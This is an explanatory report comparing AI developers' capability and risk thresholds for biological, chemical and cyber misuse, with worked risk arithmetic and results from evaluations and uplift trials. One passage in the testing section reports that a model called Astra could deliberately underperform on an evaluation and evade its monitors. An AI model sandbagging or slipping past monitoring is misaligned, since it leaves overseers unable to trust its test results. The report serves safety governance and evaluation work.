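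Jackson and colleagues argue that comparing new models with earlier AI makes a growing danger look like normal progress. They would rather compare new models with what people can do without AI. Koessler and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which companies' comparisons also include the models they expect competitors to release. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

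The comparison with existing tools is especially important for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw them after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It also warns that a comparison at release cannot show how much harm will follow, since other people can train the model further and weaken its protections.

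A developer could use two baselines, reporting both how much a release adds to the current risk and how far the total has risen since a fixed date. The first figure shows how much risk the company would prevent by holding the model back. The second would reveal risk creep, although no single company could reverse it.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold: an invented example

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer can calculate the effect of a release on risk. The developer estimates the risk if it deploys the model with safeguards, then subtracts the estimated risk if it does not deploy the model. The numbers in the following example are invented.

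Suppose that 50 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Without the model 0.1% of attempts succeed, and with it 0.3% do. The model therefore adds:

50 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 0.10 successful attacks a year

The developer has decided to accept no more than 0.01, or one extra success in a century. Its safeguards must stop enough of the added successes to bring 0.10 down to 0.01:

1 − (0.01 ÷ 0.10) = 90%

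If the developer wants a threefold margin of safety, it aims for a third of the limit, and its safeguards must stop 96.7% of attempts. The table shows what happens if the true number of attempts is 500 a year.

| | 50 attempts a year | 500 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Successes a year without the model | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Successes a year with the model, no safeguards | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Added successes | 0.10 | 1.0 |
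| Share of added successes that safeguards must stop | 90% | 99% |
| The same with a threefold margin | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| Success rate that reaches the limit without safeguards | 0.12% | 0.102% |

If the developer can show that its safeguards stop 95% of the added successes, the release is within the limit at 50 attempts a year, though without the full margin. At 500 attempts, it adds five times as much risk as the developer accepts. Tests of the model and its safeguards would give the same results in both cases, so the decision depends on the number of attempts, which is the figure a company is least able to find out for itself.

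The model may also change the number of attackers. If it makes the attack look easier and attempts rise from 50 to 100, the added successes become 100 × 0.003 − 50 × 0.001 = 0.25 a year. The safeguards must then stop 96% of them, before any margin is added.

The last row of the table gives the capability threshold. With 50 attempts a year and no safeguards, the model reaches the limit when it raises the success rate from 0.10% to 0.12%, only 1.2 times the baseline. Even with a harmless copy of the whole attack, testers could not realistically measure such a small change directly. They would need about 430,000 attempts in each group to meet the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect).

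Testers would normally study single steps instead, but small improvements multiply across steps. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 25% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 31% almost triples that, and raising it to just 26% is enough to pass the limit. By the same statistical standards, detecting a rise from 25% to 26% on a single step would take about 30,000 people in each group.

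A developer with a limit this strict would have to add safeguards before a trial could distinguish the model's uplift from zero, or else admit that it accepts more risk than its stated limit. With a limit of 0.10 instead of 0.01, it could wait until the success rate had tripled. The smallest uplift that tests must detect therefore depends on the limit and the number of attackers, and a developer that has stated neither cannot say whether its tests are sensitive enough.

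### Models that try to supply the numbers

SaferAI's method uses estimates instead of invented figures. Murray and colleagues first choose scenarios that represent the different attackers, targets and methods. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely each stage of the attack is to succeed, and the damage from a success. They first make these estimates for attacks without AI, then ask experts how the estimates would change if attackers used a model with a certain score on a relevant test. The experts give ranges, and a computer combines thousands of random draws from those ranges to show how uncertain the total is. For models above a certain score, the result might be 90% confidence that the expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

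People can check a numerical prediction against what happens. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses hardly change, something in the model is wrong. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase risk is much harder to disprove.

The weakness of this approach is its reliance on expert estimates. SaferAI's companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), supplements human experts with language models simulating experts, partly because human panels are slow to scale. A human panel estimated AI's effect in only one of the report's nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, says that checking such estimates against real outcomes is still an unsolved problem. Groups of human experts also disagree with one another, so it is unclear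 what the simulated experts should match.

Jackson and colleagues suggest using Bayesian networks to see how near a model is to a threshold, but do not propose a threshold themselves. These networks are diagrams that link uncertain quantities by probabilities. In a network for phishing, one quantity might be how convincing AI-written messages are and another how many people click on them. When new evidence changes one probability, the network updates the others. *CENTRY* (2026) also updates its estimates continually, and combines them with a "risk budget" that sets an acceptable limit for each component of the risk.

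In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to turn such estimates into a common threshold. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year ($100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculate that releasing a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview publicly through an online service would add $67.9 billion a year to that cost. To keep the increase below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

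Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. Most of their total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders also use AI, but they leave out that benefit. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, and if it cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain. The conclusion that harm from public access would exceed $1 billion therefore holds even if these assumptions change a lot, though the 1.5% figure does not. The $1 billion figure comes from Californian law's definition of catastrophic harm, which applies to a single incident, whereas the calculation adds up a year of mostly small ones.

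Their proposed threshold does not use the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least some of the time, using a fixed amount of computing. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run is not enough to cross the threshold. This does not work, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero with the type of interval they chose. Two models from April 2026 clearly cross the threshold anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Earlier models had never completed it.

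This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024, since the risk estimate shows why the capability matters and the test determines whether safeguards apply. The threshold may still be too high, however. Anterola and colleagues chose the first completed attack because it marked a clear change in what models could do, but a model might add more than $1 billion of harm before it can complete one.

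For biological weapons, they could not produce a number. Researchers can check estimates of cybercrime against breach reports and simulated attacks, but biological attacks are too rare for that. The number of attempts, chance of success and number of casualties are hypothetical. Help with planning may also barely change the overall chance of success as long as the physical stages, such as acquiring materials and spreading the agent, remain very difficult. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are already making some of those stages easier.

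Anterola and colleagues describe a threshold that developers could adopt once better estimates exist. It would apply when the model might plausibly double an attacker's overall chance of success, with the improvement coming from the difficult stages. In the invented example above, a doubling would add 0.05 successful attacks a year, five times the limit. They do not estimate the number of biological attackers, so we can't tell from their proposal whether a threshold set at a doubling would take effect too late.

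## The thresholds developers have written for biological, chemical and cyber misuse

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has none. Even for dangers that all three cover, a model can cross one company's threshold and stay below another's, mainly because the companies disagree about how much of an attack a model must help someone complete.

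Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, and Google DeepMind's framework is at version 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its framework now that models were nearing or reaching the Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), of 17 November, still uses the High and Critical levels. Both GPT-6.2 models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

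### Biological and chemical weapons

The table separates each threshold into its parts. The last column gives the tools or models to which the company compares the new one.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Task | Size of the help | Harm | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing kinds of weapon | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | "Significantly help" | Serious potential for catastrophe | No baseline |
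| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Design a new agent and deploy it | Replaces a world-leading specialist | As bad as COVID-19, or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | "Meaningful" help that enables them to do it | More frequent terrorist attacks | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical (new threat) | An expert | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | Enables the expert to do it | Possibly millions of deaths | No baseline |
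| OpenAI, Critical (automation) | Nobody, since the model works alone | Engineer or synthesise a regulated or new biological threat | Does all of it, using laboratory equipment | Possibly millions of deaths | No baseline |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out the company's reference scenarios | "Uplift" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
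| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out the company's reference scenarios | "Uplift" | Material risk of "significant but not severe harm" | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's threshold for existing weapons describe almost the same person, someone with some technical training but no expertise, but they differ on what that person has to achieve. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it enables a novice to create a known threat, whereas Anthropic's wording covers people who "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. A model that could guide a novice to a working toxin but not help spread it would be High for OpenAI and might stay below Anthropic's threshold. The difference matters because spreading the agent is one of the stages that Anterola and colleagues describe as very difficult.

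Both companies have a higher threshold for new weapons. Anthropic's applies when a model can stand in for rare human expertise. The company imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would let this team design, test, formulate and spread a new agent without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to match the threat more closely.

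OpenAI's Critical level is easier to reach in one respect, because it applies once a model enables an expert to develop a new threat, whether or not the model helps to spread it. OpenAI's example is a biological agent comparable to those in the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A, which spread easily and kill many of the people they infect. A model can also reach Critical by automating laboratory work, even if the agent produced is not new. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it ran equipment to produce a known, regulated pathogen without human help, while Anthropic would assess that model under its threshold for existing weapons.

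Google DeepMind defines its levels by the harm that would follow. This makes them a mixture of capability threshold and risk threshold, since "expected harm" normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack killing 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.2% (the figures are invented). The added expected harm is:

(0.002 − 0.001) × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year

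The phrase "at severe scale" in the threshold could describe either the attack or the expected harm. If it describes the attack, the model has crossed the threshold, because an attack that kills 10,000 people is surely severe. On that reading, a model that raised the chance of such an attack by a tiny amount would also cross the threshold, unless the company set a minimum increase. If the phrase describes the expected harm, an expected ten deaths a year may not be enough.

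The tracked level, new in version 3.1, covers attacks that would do less damage. In practice, it makes Google DeepMind review the remaining risk of a model that is too weak for the critical level. The company considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches neither level, so the words "severe" and "significant" determine whether that review happens.

The companies also differ on which weapons they include. Google DeepMind's levels cover radiological and nuclear weapons, while Anthropic's two thresholds do not. OpenAI studies nuclear and radiological risks but has no High or Critical level for them. Its High and Critical levels treat biology and chemistry together, and it relies on biological tests to decide whether a model has reached either level, because a biological attack could do more damage. As a result, a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could score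 below High on those tests, and OpenAI would then have no reason to add the safeguards it promises against both biological and chemical weapons.

### Cyberattacks

The cyber thresholds use three technical terms. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. An exploit is a program or technique that uses a flaw to break in. A hardened system is one its owners have set up to resist attack, for instance by installing every update and switching off unneeded features.

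| Threshold | Who gets help | Task | Size of the help | Harm | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Nobody in particular | Attack "reasonably hardened targets" from start to finish, or find and exploit useful flaws | Automation that removes bottlenecks | More attacks, on a larger scale | Existing limits on attackers |
| OpenAI, Critical (zero-days) | Nobody, since the model works alone | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems | Does all of it, with suitable tools | A catastrophe that one attacker could cause | No baseline |
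| OpenAI, Critical (new strategies) | Anyone who can state a goal | Devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Does everything except choose the goal | Attacks that defenders cannot predict | No baseline |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Nobody in particular | Carry out high-impact attacks | "Sufficient uplift" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
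| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | | | | |

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind says in its cyber threshold whom the model has to help. An attacker's skill matters less here than in biology, because a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, whereas someone usually has to do the laboratory work for a biological one. The omission still matters because a tool that saves an expert a week and one that lets a teenager shut down a hospital could both give "sufficient uplift", but defenders would have to prepare for them differently.

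OpenAI intends its High threshold to cover capabilities that make existing kinds of attack significantly worse, and its Critical threshold to cover threats with no ready precedent. In the cyber thresholds, much of that difference depends on whether a target is "reasonably hardened" or "hardened". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic found the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor but was still "moderately worried" about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones.

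OpenAI first applied the Critical wording on 1 September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two main examples from expert-led tests. Astra found unknown flaws (zero-days) in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account. In a separate test on recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, Astra found and used two more zero-days.

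These attacks are impressive, but the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and to flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system were not "many". It presumably reasoned that a model able to break into some of the world's best-protected software could break into much other software too. That reading is more cautious and probably right, but the wording did not require it.

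Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and for automated research. None covers help with cyberattacks. The automated research threshold includes weapons development as an example, but for now Anthropic tests only for the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, but under the current policy a model with that ability would reach a misuse threshold only if it could also help with chemical or biological weapons.

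Anthropic can still hold such a model back, and it has a separate compliance framework for Californian law. Its regular risk reports must cover at least the dangers in the policy, and can cover others. But readers of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* cannot tell in advance which cyber capability would lead Anthropic to hold a model back, or object afterwards that the company ignored its own limit.

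### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document for Californian and European legal requirements, restates the misuse thresholds of the Preparedness Framework as numbered tiers.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on the most serious risks | Legal duties in California and the EU |
| Harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident |
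| Misuse levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 |
| Models covered | Does not depend on legal limits for training computation | Models that the laws define as frontier or systemic-risk models |

Tier 2 corresponds to High and Tier 3 to Critical, with almost identical wording for biological and chemical misuse. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's Tier 2 also specifies the attacker, which High does not, by requiring that the model give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 1 covers weaker models. In biology, these offer little more than a search engine or give experts minor help. In cyber, they may give material technical help to attackers who use known methods.

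A chemical attack that killed 100 people would be well above the Frontier Governance Framework's threshold for harm but far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI kept the capability thresholds almost unchanged despite the lower limit on harm, even though a weaker model could help to cause a smaller disaster. This is consistent if High already covered models that could contribute to 50 deaths. Otherwise, some of the risk that concerns regulators falls in Tier 1. One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 is help with coordinated campaigns against several organisations, which could conceivably cause a billion dollars in losses.

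Astra creates another difficulty, because the EU's Code requires a tier that the model has not yet reached. Tier 3 is the highest cyber tier in the May document, and its wording matches the Critical threshold that OpenAI says Astra has met. To comply with the Code, OpenAI would seem to need a fourth cyber tier for capabilities more dangerous than breaking into many hardened systems without human help.

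### Limits stated as outcomes or test scores

In its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta listed disasters it wanted to prevent, such as an automated attack that takes over a well-protected company network, or people with little skill obtaining known biological weapons. It then rated each model by how much it would contribute to one of these outcomes. A model that gave significant help was at the high level, and a model that would "uniquely enable" the outcome was at the critical level. Because the help had to be unique, whether a model reached the critical level depended on what Meta's competitors had already released.

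Amazon's 2025 thresholds are closer in form to OpenAI's, but they specify who the model would be helping in both domains. The cyber threshold is met if a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of the field, could use the model to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is met if a non-expert could reliably produce and deploy such a weapon with the model's help. This is harder to reach than OpenAI's High level because the non-expert must be able to deploy the weapon as well as produce it, and do so reliably. Microsoft's 2025 framework graded each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical.

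Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI would accept the risk of releasing a system that answered less than 5% of the restricted requests in its tests. Anyone who repeats the test can check this limit, which is an advantage over thresholds that rely on words such as "meaningful". But the score measures how often the system refuses, not how useful its answers are. A model that answered 4% of the requests would pass even if it were far more dangerous than a weak model that failed by answering 10%.

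A 5% answer rate is also less protective than it sounds if attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have this chance of getting at least one answer:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse one request every time and answer another every time. Attackers also learn which wording works, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying. How dangerous a given score is therefore depends on how the company monitors its users, which the score does not measure.

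### One model against every threshold

A hypothetical model can coach a biology graduate through making a known toxin about as well as a specialist could. Its advice on spreading the toxin is poor, which would probably limit the deaths from an attack to dozens. The model cannot design new agents or run a laboratory. In cyber tests, it breaks into the networks of ordinary, reasonably well-protected companies and carries out ransomware attacks from start to finish, but it fails against the latest browsers and operating systems.

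| Threshold | Crossed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Yes | A novice can create a known threat |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | No | No new agents, and a person does the laboratory work |
| Anthropic, existing weapons | Probably not | Little help with deployment, and dozens of deaths may not be a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, new weapons | No | No new agents |
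| Google DeepMind, biology and chemistry, critical level | Probably not | The harm is unlikely to be severe |
| Google DeepMind, biology and chemistry, tracked level | Probably | There is a material risk of significant harm |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Yes | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | No | Fails against hardened targets |
| Google DeepMind, cyber, critical level | Unclear | Depends on whether many medium-sized attacks add up to severe harm |
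| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | |

OpenAI's rules would require it to treat this model as High in both domains, while Anthropic's would allow it to conclude that the model had crossed no threshold.

Suppose an update then lets the model explain how to spread the toxin well enough to kill thousands of people. Anthropic's threshold for existing weapons would apply, and Google DeepMind's critical level very likely would too. OpenAI's rating would stay at High. The company would already have needed its safeguards for the earlier version, but it would have no higher level to reflect the added danger.

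A further update might enable an expert to design a dangerous new pathogen but give no help with releasing it. The model would then be Critical under OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons would still not apply, because it requires help all the way from design to deployment. In each of these examples, the model reaches OpenAI's threshold first, but a company with a later threshold could still be more cautious if it required stronger protections below that threshold.

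### What "meaningful" and "significantly" leave open

The developers are fairly precise about the attacker and the baseline for comparison. Anthropic specifies the team's budget and the year of the AI models it compares with, and OpenAI specifies novice attackers and a 2021 baseline. They are much less precise about how much help is too much, even though they have to judge test results against that limit.

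OpenAI's framework can support opposite conclusions about whether a model gives "meaningful" help. In a hypothetical trial with invented figures, 5 out of 100 novices complete a harmless version of the laboratory work with the tools of 2021, and 10 out of 100 complete it with the model. One assessor could call the help meaningful because the number of people able to do the work has doubled. Another could argue that the model has not enabled novices to do it, because 90 out of 100 still fail.

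In OpenAI's examples for its regulatory tiers, a Tier 1 model may provide step-by-step instructions and help with common laboratory failures. A Tier 2 model gives accurate, detailed, expert-level answers that a non-specialist would struggle to find online and that let the user troubleshoot successfully. An assessor could use these examples to sort models by the quality of their advice, but the examples don't specify how many novices have to succeed. OpenAI describes the tiers as a system that "quantifies model capabilities", but they include no numerical measure of capability.

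The developers give several reasons for leaving the wording open. Google DeepMind says the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. OpenAI treats test scores as approximations of the real danger and makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, including what experts find. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because such tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for its board to approve each one.

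Companies have good reasons not to write a particular test score into a policy. A model can improve at a test without becoming more dangerous, and a test that was hard when the company chose it may soon be too easy. These are weaker reasons for not stating how large an effect counts as meaningful. A company could say that doubling novices' success rate is meaningful and let its staff choose how best to measure it.

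Numerical thresholds also cause problems, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. Anthropic considers it reached if, among other possibilities, AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is probably one of the reasons. The company revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not reached if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise have been but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing down. Because the threshold was numerical, Anthropic had to settle this question before a decision depended on it. If the definition had relied only on a word like "dramatic", the disagreement might not have surfaced until a model was ready.

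A threshold can also be fairly definite without a percentage. For Anthropic's limit on new weapons, experts could answer yes or no to whether, without the model, the team would have to recruit one of the world's few leading specialists. They might disagree about a particular model, but they would be answering the same question. The wording "significantly help" is less definite, because two assessors can agree on every fact about a model and still reach opposite conclusions.

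Anthropic acknowledges that flexible wording means developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to judge whether a developer's argument for safety is adequate, ideally under rules harmonised across countries. Until then, the company that wants to release a model also interprets its own threshold.

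## Testing whether a model has reached a threshold

Developers usually start with cheap automated tests and move to slower methods if the scores are worrying, much as NIST recommends. Next, experts probe the model. The slowest and most expensive method is an uplift trial, which compares people who have access to the model with people who don't.

This order works because a model that fails an easy test will probably fail the harder real task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model in May 2025, calls such tests "rule-out" evaluations. A low score lets the developer conclude that the model is below the threshold, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model has crossed it, because an attack also involves steps that the test leaves out. To show that it has, the developer needs a "rule-in" evaluation, which is much harder to run and usually involves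 human participants.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 two long virology tasks about acquiring a dangerous pathogen. It treated a score below 50% as ruling out the danger and a score above 80% as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold. Scores in between called for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64%. Three of the four results therefore fell in the range that called for more testing.

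Experts can notice things that a fixed set of questions would miss, such as whether the model challenges a bad plan. In Anthropic's exercises, experts work through an attack scenario with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic decided that a median rating of 2 would be a meaningful sign that the model had the capabilities described in its threshold for existing weapons. For new weapons, it looked for a rating of 4 from at least three experts, making up at least a third of the group. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

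Testers can measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks more directly, because they can let it attack real software in an isolated laboratory and watch it do what the threshold describes.

### Bringing out the model's best performance

A model looks safer than it is when testers fail to elicit its full abilities, since an attacker may later find a better way to use it. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and give it search engines and specialist software. They study its failures, rewrite the instructions and try again. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the highest score any tested version achieved on each automated biology test.

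Refusals can decide the result of a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how that people seldom write down. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%, which is below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. It refused or sidestepped another 16, which OpenAI counted as correct, raising the score to 54, or 90%. Astra would have reached the warning level if it knew the answers to just 10 of those 16, which seems likely, since it was right on 38 of the 44 questions it did answer.

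Test results also depend on how much time and computing power the model gets. When OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a hardened browser, they let it direct up to 64 subagents (helper copies working in parallel). Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The attack worked on a version that turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI treats all its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

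Testers also assume that a model is performing as well as it can. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without its monitors detecting it. Testers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this is not evidence that Astra held back in the biology tests. But a low score from a model that can do this is now weaker evidence of safety.

### Warning levels below the threshold

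Test scores are imprecise, and a model may improve between tests. Developers therefore often act on a warning level that is easier to reach than the threshold. OpenAI calls these warning levels "indicative thresholds". Astra exceeded three of the four for the High level in biology. OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution, although none of the four tests shows that a novice could make a weapon with its help.

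A developer needs to know how far a warning level is below the real danger. Anthropic originally promised a buffer large enough that, if a model passed the tests, the company should have been able to scale up its training sixfold without crossing the threshold. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. Such tests could still show that the current model lacked a capability, but not how much further the company could safely train before testing again. To establish the buffer, Anthropic would have needed to know how quickly scores rise with more training and which score corresponds to real danger. As late as 2025, it said it was unclear where to set a passing score for one biology test.

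Developers can also change their warning levels. One test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that assemble into a dangerous virus and also get past suppliers' screening. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic set the level of high concern at beating every screening method for at least one pathogen. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, it required success for all ten pathogens. Neither model reached even the level of low concern, so a reader who looked only at the verdicts would not have noticed that the level had risen. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work.

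### Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4

The trial compared groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
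| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Uplift here is the score with the model divided by the score without it. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, which Anthropic decided was too close to 2.8× to rule out the danger.

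That caution was reasonable because the groups were small. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have given an uplift of 2.8×. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would reduce the average by that much.

The trial was much less able to show that a model had crossed the upper level. The control score was 25%, so a fivefold uplift would have required an impossible average of 125%. Anthropic also gave an alternative upper level, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it would have required a score of 105%, which is also impossible. On that reading, the trial could only have ended in "ruled out" or "cannot rule out".

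Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, and Anthropic called written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks. It released Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that the company's chief scientist thought the newest models might be capable of helping would-be terrorists make biological weapons, and the trial doesn't support a stronger claim than that.

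Few other developers had published anything comparable. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed this trial for Anthropic and no trials for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

In a later trial of newer models than Opus 4, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and twelve using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and the best protocol had two critical failures.

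The same trial included five runs in which Mythos Preview worked alone, with extra tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as those from biologists using the model. Five runs are too few to read much into the small difference, but the biologists do not seem to have added much. For written work, uplift trials may increasingly measure what the model can do alone.

### Novices in a real laboratory

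A good written protocol is of limited use to someone who cannot carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave half of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to identify the right materials from a long inventory.

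The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 (5.2%) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Judges did not know which group a sample came from.

This does not show that the models were useless, because with only nine successes in total, the results are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

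Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.6). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 times (range 0.69 to 2.35).

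Both ranges include a doubling, the increase in an attacker's chance of success that Anterola and colleagues proposed as a future threshold for biological weapons. So even the largest public trial of its kind could not rule out an effect of that size. Its results do suggest that very large effects are unlikely for these models and users.

The participants used Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last weeks of the study. All of these models are now far behind the best. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, such as wrong DNA sequences, and people have had another year to learn to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. OpenAI said in September 2026 that further laboratory studies might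 still change its precautionary rating of Astra.

### Biology results in late 2026

OpenAI's biology tests for the High level compare Astra with human experts. For three of the tests, the warning level is the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. For the questions on unwritten know-how, the warning level is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

| Test | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct | Warning level |
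|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

OpenAI thinks the last two tests may have become too easy to be informative, and is considering retiring them. That would leave two tests, with Astra above the warning level on one and below it on the other. The High rating would then depend more on expert testing and laboratory studies.

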